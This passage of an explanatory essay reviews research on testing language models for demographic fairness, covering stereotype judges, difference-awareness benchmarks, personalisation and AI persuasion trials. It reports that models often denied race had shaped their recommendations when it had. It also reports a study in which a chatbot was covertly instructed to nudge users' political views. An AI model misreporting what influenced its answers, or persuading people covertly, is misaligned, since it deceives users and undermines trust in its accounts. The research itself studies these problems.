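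To check the improved judge, Eloundou and colleagues had 40 people rate each of about 50 pairs per comparison. They recruited equal numbers of raters from the two groups being compared. The table shows how closely two judge models' scores correlated with the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Groups compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 |
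| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Agreement with people is good for gender. GPT-4o's scores are nearly useless for Hispanic names, where it matched people on the direction of the stereotype in only 42% of pairs. Llama did much better on those names, although the sample had just 43 pairs. The low stereotype rates for race therefore deserve less confidence than those for gender. The researchers also picked pairs from across the range of scores, including extreme scores that are very rare in real chats. This usually raises correlations, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower than the table shows.

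People shared some of the judge's objections but not others. Asked for a joke about an expensive desire, ChatGPT gave Kimberly a line about a designer handbag and Robert one about a sports car. The judge scored this pair at 1, the maximum, and the human average was 0.78. Short biographies of someone who loves books, written for Kimberly and James, were much alike apart from "her" and "his", yet the judge scored that pair at 0.94 and people at 0.10. When Angela got a sample web search about cover letters and Anthony got one about Italian restaurants, GPT-4o also rated the difference as a stereotype, but the human average was slightly below zero.

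Over-reporting of this kind does not always cancel out in the net score. The judge's random false alarms fall equally on both sides, so the subtraction removes them. But if a pronoun reveals who received the answer, the false alarms all fall on the forward side and raise the score. The researchers therefore filtered out responses that revealed the user's gender, though the true gender rates may still be somewhat lower than the published ones.

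### What name swaps and averages leave out

Other weaknesses would make the published rates too low. People from different groups write differently and ask about different things, and changing the name on a fixed message does not capture this. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions written in minoritised dialects of English. This counts as a harm on the harm-based view because some users get worse service. A test that uses the same standard-English question under two names would miss it.

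Replaying first messages also misses anything that builds up over a conversation. The newer version adds an opening greeting, but the greeting is scripted and the user still makes only one request. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the company's summary of the 2024 study, acknowledges that not everyone shares their name and that other information probably affects fairness too. The names stood only for gender and race, not age, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT talks down to people over 65.

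An average over all chats can also hide a serious problem in one task. If a task makes up 1% of chats and has a net stereotype rate of 5%, it adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall average. A model could have several such tasks and still have a low overall average. Eloundou and colleagues therefore broke their results down by task, which is how they found the problem with stories. But about 70% of messages fell outside the 66 tasks, and a task average can also hide a few very bad requests among thousands of harmless ones.

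Even a low net rate produces many stereotyped pairs at scale. A rate of 0.1%, for example, is about 1,000 pairs in every million. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the answers contain, which a score cannot show if it counts a handbag joke the same as bad career advice.

### Whether persuasive force would count as harm

The 66 tasks include writing promotional content and developing a marketing strategy, so the 2024 study covered some persuasive writing. But it varied the name of the user who asked for the text, not the description of the people who would read it. To test the clean-energy messages, a campaign would have to apply the net score to recipients. The formula would not need to change, but hiding the groups from the judge would be harder, because a message for older women may address them as "ladies" or mention being a grandmother. Filtering out every text that reveals its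 audience could remove most of the tailored ones, while leaving them in would bring back the over-sensitivity that hiding the groups was meant to fix. Pauli and colleagues replace the gendered words by hand, which helps only when the rest of the content does not reveal the audience.

Even with a properly blinded judge, the result would depend on which differences the judge treats as minor. In Islam's audit, messages to men were more certain by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the man's message is more certain in 58.4% of random pairs and the woman's in 41.6%. A judge that counted every such difference as a harmful stereotype would produce a net score of about 0.17. If it counted only gaps of more than two standard deviations, the net score would fall to about 0.06. If it treated the difference between "could" and "will" as minor, the net score would be zero.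 A score of zero seems the most likely under the present instructions, although none of these studies has tested this.

The 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues reports differences in tone separately from its harm score, so a count of harmful differences can miss them. Among the axes of difference, career advice for women was more often personable, and restaurant recommendations for women used more emotive expressions. Performance reviews written for men suggested improvements more directly. The judge picked the expected side in only about 52% of pairs, and its labels for such features matched human opinion less well than its gender-stereotype scores did. Still, Pauli and colleagues found the same pattern of warmth for women and directness for men in persuasive texts.

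Some newer tests deliberately exclude tone. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, included a check for discrimination in a scoring rubric for training models. A grader compares the original answer with new answers to the same request with the user's demographic details removed. It is instructed to penalise only changes of substance, not changes in tone, warmth, wording or length. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a model from giving women worse medical advice. But a model could put much more pressure on one group than another without losing points, as long as the facts and recommendations stayed the same.

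Tone can also differ between groups when access and answer quality look equal. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), neither GPT-4 nor Llama refused any request, whatever age, gender or nationality the prompt stated for the user. Their answers still varied in sentiment and especially in hedging.

Some differences in pressure also fit no familiar stereotype. GPT-4o's climate messages were more forceful towards people aged 45 to 64 than towards those over 65, while Mistral's tended to be more forceful towards the older group. A judge looking for stereotypes would have no reason to flag either pattern. Quality ratings might not reveal the problem either, because a more forceful message can be a better answer to someone who asked for persuasion.

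Supporters of the harm-based view could count some of these differences as differences in quality. An unwarranted "could" makes a message less accurate, and accuracy is already one of the nine criteria. The judge would then need instructions to check whether the evidence supports the certainty a message expresses, and human raters would need to confirm that the judge can do this. Extra warmth or an additional command would still not count, because neither makes a message less accurate.

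## The case for treating groups differently when there is reason to

A model that ignored the audience would pass an equal-treatment test and have a net score of zero for harmful stereotypes, but it could still serve some readers badly. Suppose a health agency recommends a shingles vaccine from the age of 50 and asks a model for one message to people in their thirties and another to people in their seventies. A model that gave both groups the same advice would either wrongly urge the younger readers to book an appointment or fail to urge the older readers to book one.

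Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that ignoring a relevant difference between groups can itself be unfair. They use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to recognise such differences. One of their examples is the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. Another is that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because it repeats a stereotype about Muslims. In January 2025, they asked Google's chatbot Gemini for actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes, and it listed Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, first.

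On this view, a difference between the texts written for two groups is warranted if a stated fact, need or value justifies it. A tester should count unjustified differences as faults, and should also count cases where a justified difference is missing.

### Facts, values and associations

Wang and colleagues sort fairness tests into three kinds. **Descriptive** tests ask about facts, such as which of two countries has more Christians. **Normative** tests depend on a value, such as the view that age should not affect who gets a loan, and the tester has to state that value. **Correlation** tests measure what a model associates with each group, for example by comparing how it completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". The tester doesn't specify whether the completions should match the world as it is or as it ought to be, so a gap alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. Islam's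 lists of gendered words in climate messages have the same limitation. GPT-4o used "home" more for women, but calling that unfair requires a further standard, such as equal treatment.

In a literature review completed in July 2024, Wang and colleagues examined 37 fairness benchmarks for language models. They report that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring groups. The 32 include parts of benchmarks counted separately, because three of the papers contain two kinds of test. Counted by paper, the figure is 30 of 37, or about four in five. One of the 30 is the 2023 study of reference letters from which Islam took word lists. More than half of the tests were correlation tests, and only three both set a clear standard and required the model to tell groups apart.

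### Eight sets of questions

To fill the gap, Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers two groups and a third option, "no relevant difference." The correct answer is one of the groups in half of each set and "no relevant difference" in the other half.

| Set | Example where the groups differ | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Which of two countries had a higher share of Christians in 2010? | Population data |
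| Occupation | Which racial group was overrepresented among social service assistants in 2020? | US labour statistics |
| Law | Which faith could a synagogue require of its new executive director? | US case law |
| Asylum | Could Catholics or Protestants more reasonably claim persecution in Mexico in 2014? | Data on government discrimination |
| Harmful assumptions | Is it worse to assume that a man in a wheelchair did not understand a discussion, or a man with a briefcase? | Value: assumptions that fit a stereotype do more harm |
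| Offensive remarks | Is a joke about poor Africans worse than the same joke about Europeans? | The same value, applied to insults |
| Affirmative action | Should there be more effort to recruit Black or White management analysts? | Value: past discrimination in employment calls for correction |
| Cultural appropriation | Should a Lakota or a White American avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize? | Value: it is harmful to exploit another culture at its members' material expense |

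The "no difference" half stops a model from scoring well by always picking a group. In the costume contest, the matching question replaces the war bonnet with a tiara, which anyone may wear. Some sets contain far fewer than 2,000 distinct situations. For example, the legal questions that call for a difference come from 66 scenarios, each reworded about 15 times.

### The two metrics

For the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, let A be the number of answers that name the correct group, B the number that name the wrong group, and C the number that say there is no difference. For the other 1,000 questions, let D and E be the answers that wrongly name one group or the other. The two metrics are

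DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E).

DiffAware is the share of warranted differences that the model gets right. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) falls when the model also finds differences where there are none.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions where the groups differ. It names the correct group 600 times, names the wrong one 100 times, and misses the difference 300 times. On the questions where the groups don't differ, it wrongly names a group 200 times. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both.

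Either score can mislead on its own. A model that names a group in every answer, and the correct group whenever there is one, scores a perfect 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. A model that correctly identifies only 20 of the 1,000 warranted differences, but never names a group when no difference is warranted, scores 0.02 on DiffAware and a perfect 1 on CtxtAware.

### Ten models and the effect of debiasing

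In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B both scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two older fairness benchmarks, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on either new metric, DiffAware or CtxtAware. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam scored higher on CtxtAware but not reliably higher on DiffAware, so low DiffAware scores may persist as models become more capable.

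The researchers then added four debiasing instructions from earlier work to the prompts of three larger models. One was to ensure that the answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. The instructions lowered DiffAware in nearly every set, most of all where the answer depended on a value. They also led to factual mistakes. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. Instructions to recognise differences raised DiffAware on the value questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

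The same thing happens with newer models. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, published in October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to answer the affirmative-action questions again, this time without bias or stereotypes. Its DiffAware score fell from 77% to 5%, while its CtxtAware score rose to 100%. A developer who looked only at CtxtAware would have thought the instruction was a complete success.

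These results come from multiple-choice questions, which may not predict how a model writes. The questions also mostly reflect US law and Western norms and leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently, such as the one in the vaccine example.

### A missing ability or a shortcut

Zhang and colleagues propose that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to the easier rule of treating everyone the same. They compare this to a habit psychologists have described in people, of answering a simple question in place of a hard one. To discourage the shortcut, they have the model first decide whether group membership matters to the question, then answer it. They tested this with ten models on the four value-based sets. The table gives averages across the ten models, calculated from the published results. Accuracy covers both kinds of question.

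| Set | DiffAware: one step / two steps | Accuracy: one step / two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% / 52% | 29% / 40% |
| Offensive remarks | 24% / 53% | 60% / 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% / 85% | 55% / 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% / 54% | 65% / 64% |

With the two-step method, DiffAware rose in all four sets, but accuracy rose only for harmful assumptions and offensive remarks. For affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the method added mistakes on questions where groups should be treated the same, which cancelled out its gain on questions where they should be treated differently. In the first step, GPT-5.6-Luna classified group membership as relevant in 97% of the affirmative-action questions, when it was relevant in only 50%.

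The method does improve results on harmful assumptions and offensive remarks, but it is unclear why. When the researchers replaced the model's first-step decision with the opposite of the correct one, the final answers in these test sets were often about as good as with the correct decision. If the method worked because the model had recognised a relevant difference, a wrong decision should have made the answers worse than it did.

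In seven models with public weights, Zhang and colleagues also identified the neurons most active when a model is told that group membership matters, and those most active when it is told that it doesn't. Switching off 100 of them in each layer lowered scores by 14 to 20 percentage points on average, compared with less than 2 for randomly chosen neurons. When the models were given no instruction, the equal-treatment neurons were more active in over 70% of scenarios in six of the seven models. This is consistent with the models defaulting to equal treatment, but it doesn't show that they could have made the harder judgement correctly.

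Other evidence suggests that at least some models could not tell when a difference between groups was relevant. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3-8B directly whether a correct answer to each of 1,624 questions required recognising such a difference. The model answered yes 88.6% of the time, when the correct figure was about 50%. The 88.6% apparently excludes the quarter of its outputs that were refusals or unreadable. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' first step, the same model answered yes to at least 98% of the questions in every set. A tester therefore can't simply ask a model which differences are warranted.

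Training improves these judgements but can also lead a model to justify them in harmful ways. In Pan and colleagues' example, a model correctly learns that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but explains that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". Such explanations became more common as accuracy improved, and the researchers needed a further round of training to remove most of them. The same could happen in a persuasive message whose content differs between groups for good reason but whose wording is unjustified.

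### Where personalisation ends and stereotyping begins

One way to decide when to treat groups differently is by what the user wants. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) generated about 120,000 requests for advice on where to study or live. In some, the user stated their race and asked the model to keep it in mind. In others, the user only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an organisation that mainly serves Black communities or by writing in a dialect. The researchers used US government data to measure how many people of the user's race attended the recommended universities or lived in the recommended neighbourhoods.

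Stated race had the largest effect on the recommendations. Hints about race also shifted them, but dialect alone had little influence. When asked, models often denied that race had influenced their answers. With no information about race, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended neighbourhoods where on average 11% of residents were Black. For Black users, the figure was 47% when the model acknowledged that race had influenced its answer, and still 18% when it denied this. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that a model should adapt to identity only when the user wants it to, and should always disclose when it does.

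They also found that leaving out race does not make the advice neutral. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users got recommendations that reflected their race only if they revealed it. The output with no demographic cue may already suit one group best, which is a reason not to treat it as the fair version.

The rule works for someone who asks a chatbot for advice, but not for a woman who receives a campaign text, because the campaign chose the label "Female" and she never asked for a message for women. Any justification for treating her differently must rest on something other than her consent.

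General opinion is not much help either in deciding when to treat groups differently. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, asked 491 people in the US whether automatic reply suggestions should adapt to names, family roles, countries, dialect or writing style in the incoming message. People were more willing to have replies adapt to style than to names. They were split on adapting to African American English, and the 14 participants who spoke it were more likely than others to favour doing so. Those who wanted replies to follow social norms disagreed about what the norms were, with some saying that a reply to one's father should be more formal and others less. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some people may see a stereotype in what others consider a social norm.

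*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) warns that a model can match a group's average well and still be wrong about every individual in the same direction. Giving the model a user's past conversations instead of a demographic profile partly corrected this. Models also struggle to personalise only when they should. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that process speech, the models that adapted more to gender on request also tended to stereotype more when nobody had asked them to adapt.

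The strongest reasons for treating a group differently are rules that apply to everyone in it. A vaccine recommended from the age of 50 is relevant to nearly every 70-year-old. Older women have lower pensions on average, but that is a weaker reason to press all of them harder about heating bills, since many have good pensions. A message can instead state the income limit for a heating grant so that each reader can see whether she qualifies.

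### What a population figure can justify

Even an accurate statistic doesn't determine what a model should write. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models by having each invent a chief executive in the United States 30 times. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Whether that is too many depends on the standard used. Women make up 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split between women and men would give 50%. One could also hold that no particular share is required.

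Zheng and colleagues argue that a tester who wants to turn such a figure into a target has to make and defend four choices:

- what is being compared, and for what purpose
- which population counts, and why
- how much weight each person or category gets
- which data and categories to use

One approach to characters in an imagined present-day society matches their demographics to those of the country's residents, counting each person equally. It uses the current workforce as the target only when the purpose is to reproduce that workforce, as in a labour-market simulation, because who holds a job partly reflects past discrimination. Giving each category equal weight has a different drawback, because splitting one category into two increases its total share.

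The choice of target makes a large difference to the score. The researchers generated 51,840 characters and scored how far the mix of race, religion and sexual orientation was from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the population target with equal categories changed the score for the same texts by about 0.3 on average for a given country and role. A large distance from the target doesn't prove that a model is unfair without a further argument that the target is the right one and that distance from it is what makes a model unfair.

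Zheng and colleagues explicitly exclude text aimed at an audience, so their conclusions apply to persuasion only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. Even if human copywriters have always hedged more when writing to women, a tester who accepts the same gap in a model's text needs a reason to want that practice to continue.

### Applying the idea to persuasive text

A test of persuasive messages along these lines needs some prompts where the content should differ and others where it should not. The tester writes down the expected result and the reason for each before generating any text. An invented list might begin like this:

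| Feature of the message | Audiences | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to get the shingles vaccine | People in their 30s and 70s | Different | The agency recommends it from age 50 |
| Certainty that the vaccine works | Women and men in their 70s | Same | The trials found no difference by gender |
| Mention of a heating grant | Pensioners and people of working age | Different | Only pensioners can apply |
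| Certainty that solar panels cut bills | Women and men | Same | Savings depend on the house, not the owner's gender |

The reasons for treating groups differently have to be specific enough to check. If trials had found that the vaccine worked less well in one group, messages to that group should sound less certain, and the second row would change. The list also has to cover each feature of a message separately. For a multiple-choice question, it is enough to say whether the answer should differ between groups, but a vaccine message for an older reader may need different advice in the same confident tone.

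Once the tester has set a minimum size for differences in tone, the metrics work much as before. Suppose the advice should differ in 50 comparisons and does so correctly in 45, while certainty should match in another 50 but differs in 15. DiffAware is 45/50 = 0.90, and CtxtAware is 45/(45 + 15) = 0.75, meaning that a quarter of the differences counted were unwarranted. An equal-treatment test of the whole messages would count all 60 differences as faults, including the 45 correct ones.

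None of these studies has applied the two metrics to persuasive text. Pan and colleagues come closest, with 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education. Llama-3-8B handled group differences appropriately in only about 40% of its answers before they gave it extra training.

### Who writes the list

One objection is that whoever writes the list decides the result. A campaign could enter "women prefer a gentle tone" as a need, and the certainty gap in Islam's audit would then count as warranted. Honest testers will disagree too. Many people oppose affirmative action and would mark as wrong some answers that Wang and colleagues count as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this, and they invite users to choose the sets whose values they share and advise against averaging all eight.

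They reply that an equal-treatment test also makes a value judgment, usually unstated, that no difference in treatment is ever warranted. One of the older benchmarks on which GPT-4o scored well includes questions about whom to date, and counts it as a fault if the answer depends on the person's age or gender. Few people would defend that as a general rule.

The reply shows that no test is neutral, but a list is still easier to abuse than equal treatment. Equal treatment is a single rule that everyone knows in advance, and a campaign can't adjust it to excuse a particular message. A list gives its author many more choices. Writing the list before seeing any output prevents the author from excusing results after the fact, but the list can still be biased from the start.

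A tester can reduce the problem by scoring the same messages under several lists, as Zheng and colleagues compared the same characters with two targets. If people disagree about pensions and heating bills but all expect messages about solar panels to be equally certain for women and men, the gap in certainty counts against the model on every list. If the verdict depends on a single disputed entry, the tester should report the result both ways.

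## The case for judging by the effect on readers

Islam's audit shows that climate messages to women contain more hedges than messages to men, but not whether the hedges make any woman less likely to support clean energy. On the effect-based view, wording matters only for its effect on readers. A difference in wording is harmless if the versions for women and men change their readers' beliefs and behaviour equally. If one version sways its readers far more, or leaves them worse informed, it is unfair even if the counts of hedges and other words match. Testers don't have to list in advance which differences in tone are justified, because they measure each version's effect.

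### Measuring the effect in each group

The tester randomly assigns the people in each group either to read the message or to a control condition without it, then asks everyone how far they agree with its claim. The effect in a group is the average attitude of its readers minus the average attitude of its controls:

E(group) = mean attitude of readers − mean attitude of controls

disparity = E(women) − E(men)

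In a hypothetical example, support for clean energy on a 100-point scale averages 70 among women who read the message and 64 among women who didn't. Among men, the averages are 66 and 63. The message therefore raises support by 6 points among women and 3 among men, a disparity of 3 points. A tester without a control group would compare 70 with 66 and report a gap of 4 points, including the 1-point difference that exists without the message.

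To find out whether the disparity comes from the texts or the readers, the tester also shows some women the men's version and some men the women's version. If the women's version moves everybody by 6 points and the men's version moves everybody by 3, the gap comes from the texts. If women move by 6 points and men by 3 whichever version they read, it comes from the readers. A strict supporter of this view would call both cases unfair. But the only way to remove the second gap is to write a weaker message for women or a stronger one for men, which would fail an equal-treatment test.

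### Early experiments on tailoring

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether demographic tailoring persuades people. They collected ten attributes, including age, gender, education and party, from each of 8,587 people in the US, and had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages on the spot. Some people got a message tailored to their real attributes, some got one tailored to attributes they didn't have, some got a generic one, and a control group got no message. The table shows how much each kind of message raised agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points.

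| Issue | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did not do significantly better than generic ones (p = 0.23), and using more attributes didn't help significantly either. The renewable-energy messages barely changed anyone's views, perhaps because support was already very high. A campaign that tested its clean-energy messages this way might find no disparity between groups simply because the messages had almost no effect on any of them.

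*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reached a more positive conclusion about tailoring, based on seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants. In the first, 120 people compared iPhone ads that GPT-3 had written for opposite personality types, such as extraverts and introverts. People one standard deviation higher in extraversion preferred the extravert ad by an extra 0.40 standard deviations. The researchers found similar preferences for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. In a repeat with 471 people, the preferences were weaker, at 0.29 for extraversion, but they largely persisted even when participants knew that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities.

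Salvi and colleagues measured changes of opinion in debates with GPT-4. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists two comparisons from that experiment, one with personalisation and one without, each with 300 participants. Both compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so GPT-4's advantage over them when it had demographic information doesn't by itself show how much the information added to its persuasiveness.

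### Why the answers differ

The experiments measured different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts measured agreement with a policy, while Matz and colleagues' iPhone studies measured which ad people found more effective. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also used ratings of persuasiveness, for political ads matched to personality. Hölbling and colleagues point out that such ratings may overestimate real persuasion. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, for example, people who read a correctly tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say their message would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, but the tailored message didn't change their views any more than the generic one did.

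The experiments also tailored text to different traits. Teeny, one of Matz's co-authors, thinks demographic information may be too broad for effective personalisation, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* Hackenburg and Margetts responded in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that traits such as party, race, age and gender do shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information about voters but rarely have personality scores. Their experiment is closer to what a campaign does when it types "Female, 65+" into a prompt.

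### Larger trials with conversations

In later trials, people talked to the model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some had also been trained with details such as age, gender and education. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average, and never more than 1 point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points.

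Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, got a similar result before Poland's 2025 presidential election. They randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences differed by 9.9 points on a 100-point scale. Without personalisation, the difference was 1.6 points smaller, which could easily be chance. The difference was 7.7 points smaller when the model had to avoid facts and evidence.

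Another experiment, described by Petrova (2026) in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, found that neither customised messages nor conversation was more persuasive than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), most work on AI persuasion concerns public policy and uses samples from the US and UK. Tailoring might matter more for messages about shopping or health.

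A small average gain from tailoring doesn't rule out a disparity, so checking for one requires results for each group. If tailoring made messages 2 points more effective for men and 2 points less effective for women, the average gain would be zero, but the disparity would be 4 points.

### Effects by age, gender and education

Few trials report effects by group. Hackenburg and Margetts found that the effect of tailored messages did not differ significantly by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. It did differ significantly by age, with people aged 46 or older more persuaded than younger people. But with six traits tested, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would appear significant even if none mattered.

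In Lin and colleagues' Polish trial, age was the most important predictor of the effect, but in the opposite direction, with smaller effects for older people. In their Canadian trial, the most important predictor was trust in AI. These analyses were exploratory, and the Polish trial used conversations about candidates rather than messages about policies, so the two age results don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that no age group is always easier to persuade.

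None of these results shows whether the gender gaps in certainty or warmth found in the text audits affect readers. Testing that would take a trial in which women and men read both the version written for women and the version written for men. Hackenburg and Margetts' test of wrongly tailored messages comes closest, but those messages combined gender with up to eight other attributes.

### Which features of a text change minds

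Hackenburg and colleagues have the best evidence on what makes text persuasive. They randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to moral values, and counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. An instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval is wide (0.05 to 0.99) because there were so few strategies.

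The effect of emotional language is less certain. In charitable-giving experiments reviewed in *Sensed but Not Told*, changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and Verberne (2026) varied an assistant's warmth and whether it framed advice around the user's interests and background. The cues that changed persuasion did not detectably change how much people relied on the assistant, so the researchers recommend measuring decisions too.

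If these results hold for short messages, some differences between texts matter more than others. Pauli and colleagues found warmer language in texts for women and more appeals to logic in texts for men. The difference in appeals to logic may affect readers more, if it means that men get more facts. Islam's PBI doesn't count facts, so two messages with the same score could differ in how many facts they contain, the feature most clearly linked to persuasion.

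More claims don't always leave readers better informed. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A group given more purported facts could therefore be both more persuaded and more misled. A test of effects should check what readers know afterwards as well as what they support.

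### Slight persuasion in everyday use

The case for equal treatment rests partly on the idea that slight differences add up over many messages. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a similar idea with 3,160 registered voters who used a purpose-built chatbot. For 1,422 of them, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only briefly and where the subject fitted. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and 632 of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

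Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Weekly surveys did not clearly show that the effect grew over time.

This is some evidence against the idea that slight slants accumulate, but participants had little exposure. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, and the group averaged only about 1.2 conversations per person in which it argued its assigned side. A child who hears a stereotyped story every night gets far more exposure. Velez and colleagues also studied a policy opinion, not beliefs about what women and men are like. The result still shows that effects can be much smaller in everyday use than in a survey experiment, which makes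 any disparity between groups harder to detect.

### Comparing influence with public deliberation

A larger effect isn't always worse. If a vaccine message persuades more women than men because it gives women better information, the men are worse off. The tester needs a standard for how far, and in which direction, a well-informed reader's views would shift.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss policies in small groups and question competing experts. The paper argues that people can accept this process as legitimate without agreeing on which way opinions ought to move.

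Researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and a control group discussed travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the chats with the change in the original poll.

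The changes tended to go in the same direction, both for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and for the other political ones (p = 0.02). The control group showed no such match. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the gap did not change significantly after the chats. The models' replies may have matched what people wanted to hear, although Hewitt and colleagues did not test this explanation.

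Participants rated GPT-5's conversations lower than those of other models on most qualities, yet the six models changed opinions to a similar degree. This is another reason not to substitute ratings for measured effects.

A tester could turn this into a fairness test by comparing how closely the model's influence matches the polls for women and men, or for older and younger people. A model whose influence resembled deliberation for men but not for women would deserve a closer look even if it moved both groups by the same amount. Hewitt and colleagues found that the match held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion, but those are not the demographic groups audits usually compare.

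The standard has limits because polls go out of date, the polls in the study were all American, and organisers still choose what participants read. A model could also inform people better than a poll did and score lower as a result. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating large mismatches one by one.

### The cost of detecting a disparity

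An effect-based test needs far more people than a test of whether a message works at all. Suppose N people take part, half read the message, and attitudes have a standard deviation of σ in every group. The standard error of the average effect is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

Now split the sample equally into women and men. Each group's effect rests on N/2 people, so its standard error is 2σ/√(N/2). The difference between the two effects carries the error of both:

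√(4σ²/(N/2) + 4σ²/(N/2)) = 4σ/√N.

When two groups of readers are the same size, the standard error of the difference between the text's effects on them is twice the standard error of its average effect. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample, a tester needs four times as many people to detect a difference between the groups as to detect an average effect of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, the tester needs sixteen times as many.

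For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The required samples are then:

| What the tester wants to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.2 standard deviations | 784 |
| A difference of 0.2 between women and men | 3,136 |
| A difference of 0.1 between women and men | 12,544 |

Asking people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them can reduce all three numbers, but the ratios between them stay roughly the same. Comparing four age groups, or several themes separately, would take even more people.

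The trial by Velez and colleagues shows how hard it is to compare effects between groups. The standard error of its average effect was 0.018, so the standard error of a difference between two equal halves of the sample would be about 0.036. The trial could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 0.1 standard deviations or more, three times the average effect. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, but this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A finding of "no significant difference by gender" in a trial of this size is weak evidence that the effects are equal.

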